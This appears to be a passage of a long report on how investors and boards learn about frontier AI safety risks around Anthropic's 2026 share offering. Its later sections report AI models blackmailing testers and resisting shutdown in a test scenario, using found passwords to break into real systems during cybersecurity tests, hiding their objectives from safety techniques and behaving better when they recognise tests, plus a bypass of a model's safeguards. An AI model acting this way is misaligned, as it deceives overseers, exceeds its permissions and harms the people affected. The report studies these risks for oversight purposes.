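The main reply to Tallinn is that labs still depend on other people's money. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, puts Anthropic's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion, most of them running into the 2030s. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, and the share sales raised about $117 billion more. The remaining $650 billion or so would have to come from customers or from new investors and lenders. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast enough that customers might cover much of it. If growth stalled, the new investors and lenders it turned to would have more influence than any Class A shareholder.

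A lab that needs money would ask its suppliers early on. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic, offers loans to help pay for it and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and has $10 billion left to provide after buying shares. A financier in this position could require the lab to complete its safety tests before each payment. But Broadcom earns more when Anthropic uses more equipment. Google develops its own models, so a demand from Google to slow down would look like an attack on a competitor.

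Ordinary lenders have fewer conflicts of interest, but charging a higher interest rate would do little to make a lab safer. An extra percentage point on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year, while a lab in the example gains $30 billion by releasing first. The power to refuse the next loan would matter more, particularly if several large lenders set the same condition and the lab could not raise the money elsewhere.

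Insurers have made other industries safer. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them, and owners had to fix the faults its inspectors found. This worked because boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which ones were dangerous, and because it could afford to pay for an explosion. The worst AI accidents are too rare to learn from in this way and too expensive for an insurer to cover. Insurers may prefer to avoid the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. Even an exclusion could have some effect, because a business that loses its cover might demand better evidence of safety from the lab that supplies its model.

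### Founder control as protection

If investors would push labs to go faster, labs may be safer when investors have little power. Anthropic's founders were to get extra votes to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In the payoff table, a founder who cares about more than profit can choose to wait and accept the loss. An ordinary board that chose to wait would have to explain the loss to shareholders who could replace the directors.

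Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than shareholders' financial interests. The votes held by Anthropic's founders would also make a hostile bid very difficult, and the founders have less to gain from a higher price because they have pledged to give away most of their shares.

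The protection lasts only as long as the founders want to be careful. They compete with other labs, and Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally suggests that they feel that pressure despite their control. If they became less cautious, the Trust might be able to replace enough directors to stop them, but only with the employees' support. The founders' share would block a universal owner that wanted more testing as firmly as a hedge fund that wanted less.

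## Which sources investors, analysts and boards use

The four views start from different beliefs about what investors know. Defenders of existing disclosure believe that someone with money at stake has already read the safety research, while Calvello believes that hardly anyone has asked about it. Evidence can settle part of this disagreement. Nearly everyone who manages money hears about a dramatic failure within a day or two. A technical result that explains the failure, or makes another seem more likely, usually reaches only specialists unless a journalist reports it.

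Private advice is the main gap in the evidence, since a hedge fund can hire a former lab researcher without telling anyone. But pension trustees, stewardship staff and directors mostly rely on channels that outsiders can at least partly examine.

| Channel | Main users | Usual delay | What it tends to leave out | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial press | Nearly everyone | Hours to a day | Technical causes | Subscribers and advertisers |
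| Analysts' notes | Fund managers, corporate finance teams | Days to weeks | Dangers with no obvious effect on earnings | Subscribers, or a bank's clients |
| ESG data and ratings | ESG and stewardship teams | Months to a year | How a lab's models behave | Mostly investors; charities fund some free datasets |
| Proxy advisers | Teams that vote shares | Annual, before shareholder meetings | Matters unrelated to a vote | Investors; ISS also has a business that advises companies |
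| Safety scorecards | Journalists, policy staff, some corporate buyers | Up to six months | Recent incidents; safety in a particular product | Mostly charities |
| Evaluators' and forecasters' reports | Labs, governments, specialists | Weeks to months | Financial consequences | Donors and governments |
| Specialist newsletters | People already interested in AI | Days to weeks | Financial consequences, usually | Donors or readers |
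| Direct contact with labs | Strategic investors, large customers, some stewardship teams | From the same day to never | Whatever the lab keeps back | The investor or customer, in staff time |

### The press, technical reports and newsletters

In July 2026 the press covered the Hugging Face break-in quickly but repeated OpenAI's mistaken explanation of it. Most investors probably never saw the correction, which METR and Redwood Research published in their report weeks later.

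METR gets most of its funding from donations, so it doesn't need fees from the labs, but it does need access to their models and records. Government testers also depend on the labs for access. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* repeats a Financial Times report that the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. Even so, investors could not have obtained the institute's assessment of that model before launch.

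Newsletters are easier to read than evaluators' reports. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, advertises its newsletter with the words "No technical background required". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, covered new models from three companies, an open letter on economic disruption, a mathematical result and a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The issue appeared on 21 July, 12 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6, which it covered. It did not list the Hugging Face break-in among its subjects, though Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier. OpenAI admitted responsibility only on 21 July, so the editors had little chance to see the break-in's importance.

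The same issue reported that, at the US government's request, OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess what it could do. An equity analyst could have used this, because a lab's income from a new model can depend on a government safety check. An analyst who followed only earnings and product launches might have missed why the wider release was delayed.

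### What surveys of investors and boards cover

ESG ratings firms such as MSCI sell scores that let an investor screen thousands of companies without researching each one. Privacy and data security is among the main topics in the scores for software companies. The largest free dataset on companies' AI practices comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. They examined 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, using public disclosures and the companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

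*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), published by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reached investors through the trade press. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it* reports that 44% of the companies studied disclosed an AI strategy, but only 13% publicly committed to a recognised governance framework. The items closest to frontier safety are basic controls. About 12% of companies disclosed policies to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their AI models. A company without such a register may not know which of its products would fail if a lab withdrew a model. Portfolio Adviser calls the gaps a potential "unpriced risk", but disclosure rates can't show whether investors have already priced it in.

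Proxy advisers have counted how many boards oversee AI. Glass Lewis' *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) found that 28% of S&P 100 companies reported both board oversight of AI and an AI policy in their disclosures for 2025. The Society for Corporate Governance's summary (2026) lists the separate figures as 54% for oversight and 45% for a policy, so about 29% disclosed neither. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covered 3,048 US companies, and ISS-Corporate, which advises companies, reported on the S&P 500.

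| Companies reviewed | Share disclosing board oversight of AI | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 100 | 54% | Glass Lewis |
| S&P 500 | 22% | ISS-Corporate |
| 3,048 US companies | 8% | ISS |
| 2,972 companies worldwide | 40% | Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO |

The American figures are compatible if the biggest companies disclose the most. If all three reviewers counted the same things, the rate would be 54% for the S&P 100, about 14% for the other 400 companies in the S&P 500 and about 5% for the rest. The worldwide figure is higher partly because companies could report their practices in a survey, and perhaps because European companies disclose more. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (2026) reports AI policies at more than half of large continental European companies but about 21% of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies.

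Boards that oversee AI on paper may also rarely discuss it. *Responsible AI in practice*, the research library Altiorem's summary of the UNESCO report, says that only 14% of boards regularly discuss AI and 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI expertise.

In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors wanted companies to disclose clearly how the board oversees AI. In ISS's annual survey, 58% of investors thought that companies making significant use of AI should now apply a global framework to evaluate its risks. Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that only 165 investors responded to the ISS survey, down from 199 the year before, so 58% is at most about 96 institutions. Investors that answer a governance survey probably care more about governance than those that don't.

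Between October and December 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY talked to stewardship leaders at investors managing $55 trillion. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* groups their comments under board oversight, directors' technology skills, effects on the workforce, returns on AI spending and investors' own use of AI. Over half (53%) worried about the workforce, particularly that AI would replace the junior jobs in which future leaders learn. Some asked whether employees had a channel for raising concerns about AI. That question would be useful at a frontier lab, where an engineer may notice a dangerous result before the board does. EY gives the investors' total assets but not their number, so a few large managers could account for most of the $55 trillion.

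Sodali, which advises companies on shareholder relations, reviewed the documents of 65 large investment managers for *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026). It found that 26 set explicit expectations on AI governance, another 15 described talking to companies about it, and 24 did neither. Majority Action found no mention of AI in the voting policies of the 25 largest US managers, but Sodali also counted position papers, which may explain much of the difference. The managers Sodali reviewed mainly want skilled boards, an ethics policy, attention to AI in strategy and risk management, and clear reporting on all of these. Among the 30 largest companies listed in London, 13 mentioned AI training for the board and four discussed directors' AI skills.

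None of the published results covers frontier safety. That is reasonable for surveys about thousands of banks, retailers and manufacturers, which don't train frontier models. EY's conversations are stronger evidence of low investor interest, because the investors could have raised the subject themselves and many of them surely own shares in Alphabet and Microsoft. But those conversations took place before the July 2026 incidents, and Sodali published in late August, too soon for most managers to have rewritten their policies. EY and Sodali sell advice to boards, so both have a commercial reason to say that investors expect more.

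Even when stewardship staff learn of a safety finding, it may not reach the people who pick the shares. In Glass Lewis's 2026 survey of stewardship teams, 44% named better feedback between themselves and investment teams as a priority, and 49% still tracked their meetings with companies in spreadsheets and other general-purpose tools. AI could make some of this easier. Investors told EY they use it to combine datasets and condense research, and a model could summarise METR's 91-page report in a minute. That model may well be made by one of the labs, which is a good reason to check the summary against the report.

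### Safety scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the best-known scorecard of labs' safety practices. It appears twice a year, and the fourth edition, from July 2026, was still the latest at the start of December. For that edition, seven academics and campaigners graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing.

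| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. It was the weakest area, and even the two leading companies earned a D+.

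A trustee with ten minutes would learn more about the labs from this table than from most ESG reports, provided the letter grades don't mislead them. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but it missed the 2.3 cutoff for a C+ by only 0.02. Each of the seven reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether they agreed. Two indicators give companies credit for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. With 37 indicators in total, these two probably have little effect on the ranking, but an investor who opposes the institute's campaign could reasonably exclude them.

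News of the index spreads quickly. Jain (2025) reported the previous edition on Stocktwits, a site for retail investors, the day it came out. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the July edition's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. A shareholder could see that as bad for safety or as good for the next product launch.

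The institute stopped collecting evidence for the grades on 3 June, before either lab disclosed a break-in, so the grades were six months out of date by December. A newer tracker covers how models behave as autonomous agents, which is closer to what went wrong in July. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that the tracker showed large differences between leading models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

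### Where safety enters PitchBook's valuation of Anthropic

Analysts' notes matter more than scorecards to people who decide what a lab is worth. PitchBook, a Morningstar-owned firm that sells data and analysis on private companies, published its note on Anthropic on 9 June 2026, eight days after the lab filed its confidential draft prospectus. Banks' analysts were slower because a bank that helps to sell new shares usually waits 25 days before publishing research on them, which for Anthropic meant mid-December.

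PitchBook scored Anthropic on five aspects of business quality.

| Aspect | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Durability of its competitive advantage | 20% | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Independence in computing supply | 15% | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **8.2** |

Safety is not one of the five. The closest is governance, which covers Anthropic's duty to balance its mission against shareholder returns, the position of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' control. The note treats these mainly as legal uncertainties that might delay the offering or weaken shareholders' rights. If Anthropic scored zero for governance, its total would still be 6.6, well ahead of OpenAI's 4.8.

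PitchBook's scores for other companies show that this kind of quality has little to do with safety. PitchBook gave xAI 5.0, slightly above OpenAI, but the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI more than three times xAI's score. PitchBook's lowest score, 2.3, went to Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no revenue that was founded in 2024 solely to build safe superintelligence. These results are sensible for a measure of commercial strength, but they would badly mislead an investor who used them to judge how careful the labs are.

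The same fact can also be evidence of both a product's value and a safety risk. PitchBook cites Claude's role in writing more than 80% of Anthropic's production code as the strongest internal proof of the product's value. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September that his main worry was AI systems helping to build ever more capable successors. Writing code for people to review is only an early step towards that, but an analyst who counts Claude's coding in Anthropic's favour could also ask how the company checks the code.

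PitchBook's valuation depends on revenue in 2030 and on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Safety could affect either, but its cost is the easiest effect to see. The note projected that Anthropic would spend 56 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, giving a gross margin of 44%. If running a second AI model to monitor every conversation raised this spending to 61 cents, the margin would fall to 39%, just below the 40% that PitchBook thought necessary to justify Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. PitchBook's calculation would include the cost of monitoring without accounting for any accident it might prevent.

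An analyst could correct for this through the discount rate, the annual percentage by which a valuation marks down future cash. PitchBook used 12% and assumed long-run growth of 3%. If there is a 1% chance each year that an accident or the reaction to it destroys the company, a rough adjustment is to raise the rate to 13%. That would cut the present value of cash flow expected from 2030 onwards by about 13%, which would take about $127 billion off $965 billion. PitchBook's 12% may include some general allowance for disaster, but the note doesn't link the rate to accidents. The 1% is invented, and the hard part would be finding a defensible figure. Forecasters try to estimate such risks, but the note cites none of them.

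PitchBook also listed ten developments that would change its recommendation, and none concerned a model's behaviour. Its tail risks were a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a poor debut for SpaceX. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models offline because the US government had restricted access to them over a security concern. However, Rolfes, who wrote the note, called rogue models a real investment risk in the Morningstar interview, so the omission has more to do with the scorecard's design than with the analyst's understanding.

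### What customers and partners find out

Corporate strategists often have a better source than investors do, because their companies use the models. According to PitchBook, more than 1,000 companies paid Anthropic over $1 million a year. A company about to give an AI agent access to its files and payment systems has reason to find out how the agent might fail.

Companies buying AI usually begin with a vendor review, which checks a supplier's finances, security and legal terms. These reviews were designed for ordinary software, so they cover data protection well but reveal much less about what a model might do unasked. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the Future of Life Institute's grades to corporate buyers as a vendor issue, but warned that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use. A system card is more specific because it covers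 one model, but the lab writes it before the customer connects the model to any other systems.

Large customers run their own trials, which catch common failures well but are poor at ruling out rare ones. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious error, the customer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. A company that then gives the agent 10,000 similar tasks a day could still see up to about 30 serious errors a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 30,000 test tasks without a serious error.

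Amazon has exceptional access as Anthropic's investor, cloud supplier, business partner and competitor. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers tested Claude Fable 5 after its release and found a way past some of its safeguards against revealing software flaws. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises press reports that Amazon took the findings to the White House and that the Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first. Officials later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

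In this case, a safety finding went from a company's researchers to the government and forced a lab to withdraw its best products within days. Amazon's management may have known of the finding before ordinary investors did. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so the information mattered to its finances too.

Other investors had good reason to be careful with the finding. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competing models could reveal the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of a model that writes secure code. Amazon also sells competing models and develops its own. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Amazon may simply have been alarmed, but a competitor's test is more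 persuasive after someone with no stake in the result has repeated it.

Most shareholders can only write to a company and ask for a meeting. After three years of approaching companies about ethical AI, the World Benchmarking Alliance coalition began publishing how responsive each one had been, which helps other investors decide which companies are worth writing to. Investors who get a reply from a company's investor-relations office still haven't spoken to the people who test its models.

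### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Sometimes researchers go straight to the public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). No technical report on AI safety reaches that many people, and the readers probably included many investors.

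Coxon disclosed no new test result or incident. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Fortune's headline on an Associated Press story referred to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but the three years covered his time at both companies. Someone who read only the headline would have thought he knew much more about Anthropic than he did.

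There are still reasons to take him seriously. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up money to say this. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Investors learned more from his colleagues' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger, who said Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also stressed that current models posed little risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that key staff who stayed had not publicly supported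 earlier resignations over safety in this way.

Analysts can't factor a 10% chance of human extinction into a valuation, because no investor would survive to profit from a correct forecast. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is easier to use, because an investor could ask Anthropic what it would do if its models became more capable before it had a plan. The remark came from the person responsible for the work, seven weeks before the company published its prospectus. City AM covered the dispute as a complication for the share offering. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

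Coxon's most practical point for corporate customers was that models "know when they're being tested", as he told Axios, and think about it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its error rate will be lower in a customer's trial than in real use. Customers can reduce this problem by making trials resemble ordinary work and continuing to check a sample of real tasks after the agent goes live.

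### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

All of these channels depend on people inside the labs being willing to share what they know. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

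OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reason to fire someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety, and it may be unable to explain the firing without revealing more secrets.

In either case, the dismissals could reduce the supply of information. The three researchers feared that how OpenAI had described their departure had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who sees a colleague fired over contact with METR may answer only the exact question an evaluator asks, or send every reply through a lawyer. METR would struggle to notice what it was missing. With less complete records, METR might not have caught OpenAI's mistake about the agents' motives in its August report.

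Changes in how OpenAI organises its safety work also make it harder for outsiders to know whom to ask. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and that its head of safety was leaving as the company merged safety work into research. Combining the two could improve safety if it gives the researchers who build models more responsibility for how the models behave. But an investor who followed the Mission Alignment team now has to find out who does its work.

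Staff at labs other than OpenAI may also hesitate to talk. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signs it from speaking badly of the company. Investors can ask a lab for the standard wording of such agreements and ask whether staff need permission to answer an evaluator's questions. They could also ask OpenAI whether METR may publish its next findings without the company's approval.

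## What company filings say about AI safety

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models was shared voluntarily, but the law requires securities filings, and a company can be sued for misleading investors in them. They are therefore the fairest test of the view that existing disclosure is enough. If that view is right, companies should have warned investors about most kinds of AI failure before those failures occurred, and a lab's prospectus should match what its researchers say elsewhere.

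### Matching 1,901 incidents to filings

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues ran the largest test of the first point. They collected 9,001 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which an AI system had contributed to harm, using three public databases that rely on news coverage. They then identified the organisations that had provided or deployed each system. Of these, 328 were registered with the SEC, and the researchers collected 18,229 of their filings.

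Companies can't describe a specific incident before it happens, so the researchers looked for warnings about the same type of harm. They assigned each incident, and each passage about an AI risk in the companies' filings, to one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities or false information. An incident counts as previously disclosed if the company's risk factors in force at the time mentioned its type. It counts as disclosed afterwards if the company's next annual or quarterly filing mentioned the type, or if the company reported the incident itself.

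In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The researchers classed this incident as covered because Alphabet's filings before and after it warned about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The researchers classed that incident as missed because neither filing mentioned that type of harm.

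Only 1,901 of the incidents involved a company with filings from both before and after.

| | Risk type disclosed before | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | Covered: 845 (44.5%) | Eventually disclosed: 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | Dropped: 7 (0.4%) | Missed: 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the cases, therefore, the company did not disclose that type of incident either before or after it happened. This doesn't show that the companies broke the law, because a harm can be serious for its victims and still too small to matter to a large company's shareholders.

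How often filings covered an incident depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors, broke down or had a security flaw. They covered only 2% of harms to social systems (4 of 169), which include disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference lies in who can make the company pay. Someone injured by a car's driver-assistance software can sue the manufacturer, but a reader whose newspaper lost its audience has nobody obvious to sue. Filings covered a little under half of discrimination and privacy incidents, whose victims can complain or claim compensation.

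A company that warns about many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had previously disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Luck clearly can't explain why companies had disclosed so few of the social harms. But the real rate for system failures was only eight percentage points above the shuffled rate, so investors can learn little from these warnings about which failures a particular company is likely to have.

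Investors also learned little from filings once an incident had happened. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After most of the covered incidents, they either left the relevant warning unchanged or edited it without adding anything about the risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its risk factors without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. In 2019, when it was still called Facebook, the company paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of users' data as hypothetical when it knew the misuse had happened.

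### Why the share of missed incidents fell

Disclosure has improved since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

| Kind of harm | Share missed, earlier period | Share missed, later period |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since) |
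| Harms to social systems | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since) |

Some of this improvement took the companies very little effort. Once a company has warned that its AI may produce false information, every later incident of that type counts as covered. Alphabet alone accounts for 165 of the 307 system failures that filings covered in 2024–26, so a few sentences in its risk factors could greatly affect the total. The number of disclosed incidents rose from about 20 to about 70 a quarter, while the number of missed incidents stayed at about 25 to 35.

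The biggest companies differ widely in how often they had disclosed a type of risk before an incident involving it. Tesla had done so for 93% of its incidents, which were mostly accidents involving driver assistance. The rate was 41% for Meta, 17% for Apple (12 of 72 incidents) and 5% for Amazon (8 of 150). One explanation for the low rates is that a single AI failure is too small to matter to shareholders in a company of that size, particularly if its main business isn't AI.

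The study leaves out private companies, which is its most serious gap for frontier safety. OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse is also under-represented, at 43% of all incidents but 8% of the matched ones, often because nobody could identify the company whose AI was involved. The system failures that filings covered so well don't include AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, which the repository classifies separately. The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether investors would get any warning of a model that breaks out of a test.

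The matching is also generous. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, two independent coders agreed that the company's warning described the actual harm in 89, but almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Without those matches, the share of incidents covered would fall from 44.5% to about 22%. Even if a warning about any kind of AI harm had counted, the filings would not have covered 26% of the incidents.

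Anthropic's Claude models did most of the classifying, although they agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The databases depend on journalists, so they omit incidents that never reached the press.

### More companies mention AI, but few say much

The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Allmendinger and colleagues cite these figures from the Conference Board, a business research group.

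The rise extends beyond the largest companies. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The reports for 2024 averaged only 2.7 distinct sentences about AI risk per company. Twenty-six percent of the companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, which suggests that many of them were warning about a technology they barely used.

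The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risks from 50 companies: the ten largest technology firms, 20 chosen at random and 20 that had mentioned AI for the first time and only as a risk. Legal and competitive risks came up most often. The companies wrote more than before about cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many of the warnings were generic or didn't explain what the company was doing about them.

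A warning that most companies give does little to help an investor choose between them. If 72 out of 100 companies name AI as a risk, the investor can distinguish them from the other 28, but still knows almost nothing about which of the 72 have weak controls. Defenders of existing disclosure rules predicted that a special rule for AI would produce boilerplate, but companies are already writing boilerplate about AI without one.

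### What Anthropic told investors about its models

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares technology companies' filings and finds that the risk factors in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Reading Anthropic's risk factors carefully would take about five hours.

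The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. SEC staff review a prospectus and can ask for changes, but they don't test the company's models.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern. Anthropic also warned that an AI catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could pay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance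 that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Evan Hubinger's September estimate was above 10%. Risk factors don't have to include probabilities, but a reader who knows these figures will take the warning more seriously than one who assumes that lawyers added it as a precaution.

The State of AI, an online publication, argued in September that Anthropic had little to lose by discussing existential risk, and that doing so had for years helped set the company apart from its competitors. Exaggerating or playing down a belief is harder in a prospectus, because the company's officers and directors sign it and can be personally liable for its contents.

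The most useful passages for an investor concern alignment. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that AI agents might soon do more work than human reviewers can check. These warnings affect how much an investor should rely on the company's more reassuring statements. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. That view of current models depends on tests that, according to the prospectus, may be getting less reliable.

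System cards give more detail about what the models do. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it few other options. Without those details, an investor can't tell whether the "behaviour resembling blackmail" happened to a customer or was deliberately elicited in a test.

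Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained access to real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Its July account had covered three models, so at least one more case had come to light since. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, but a model that breaks into a company to finish its task can do as much damage as one pursuing its own goals. Anthropic's statement is consistent with the July account but omits that account's most worrying detail, that one model had identified its target as real and continued.

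No outsider checked these statements for investors. The closest thing to an independent check was a review of part of another document, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The evaluator METR published the review six days before the prospectus came out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect better terms in future.

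### AI that does Anthropic's research

Anthropic also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors' training. This danger is more specific than those described in most risk factors. It also helps explain why falling confidence in alignment tests matters so much, since the company would be relying on its models to help check other models.

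Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a model called Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, so this estimate may also be too high.

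The most important safety disclosure came a week after the original filing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and reaching it triggers extra safety rules. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, which outsiders can't reproduce.

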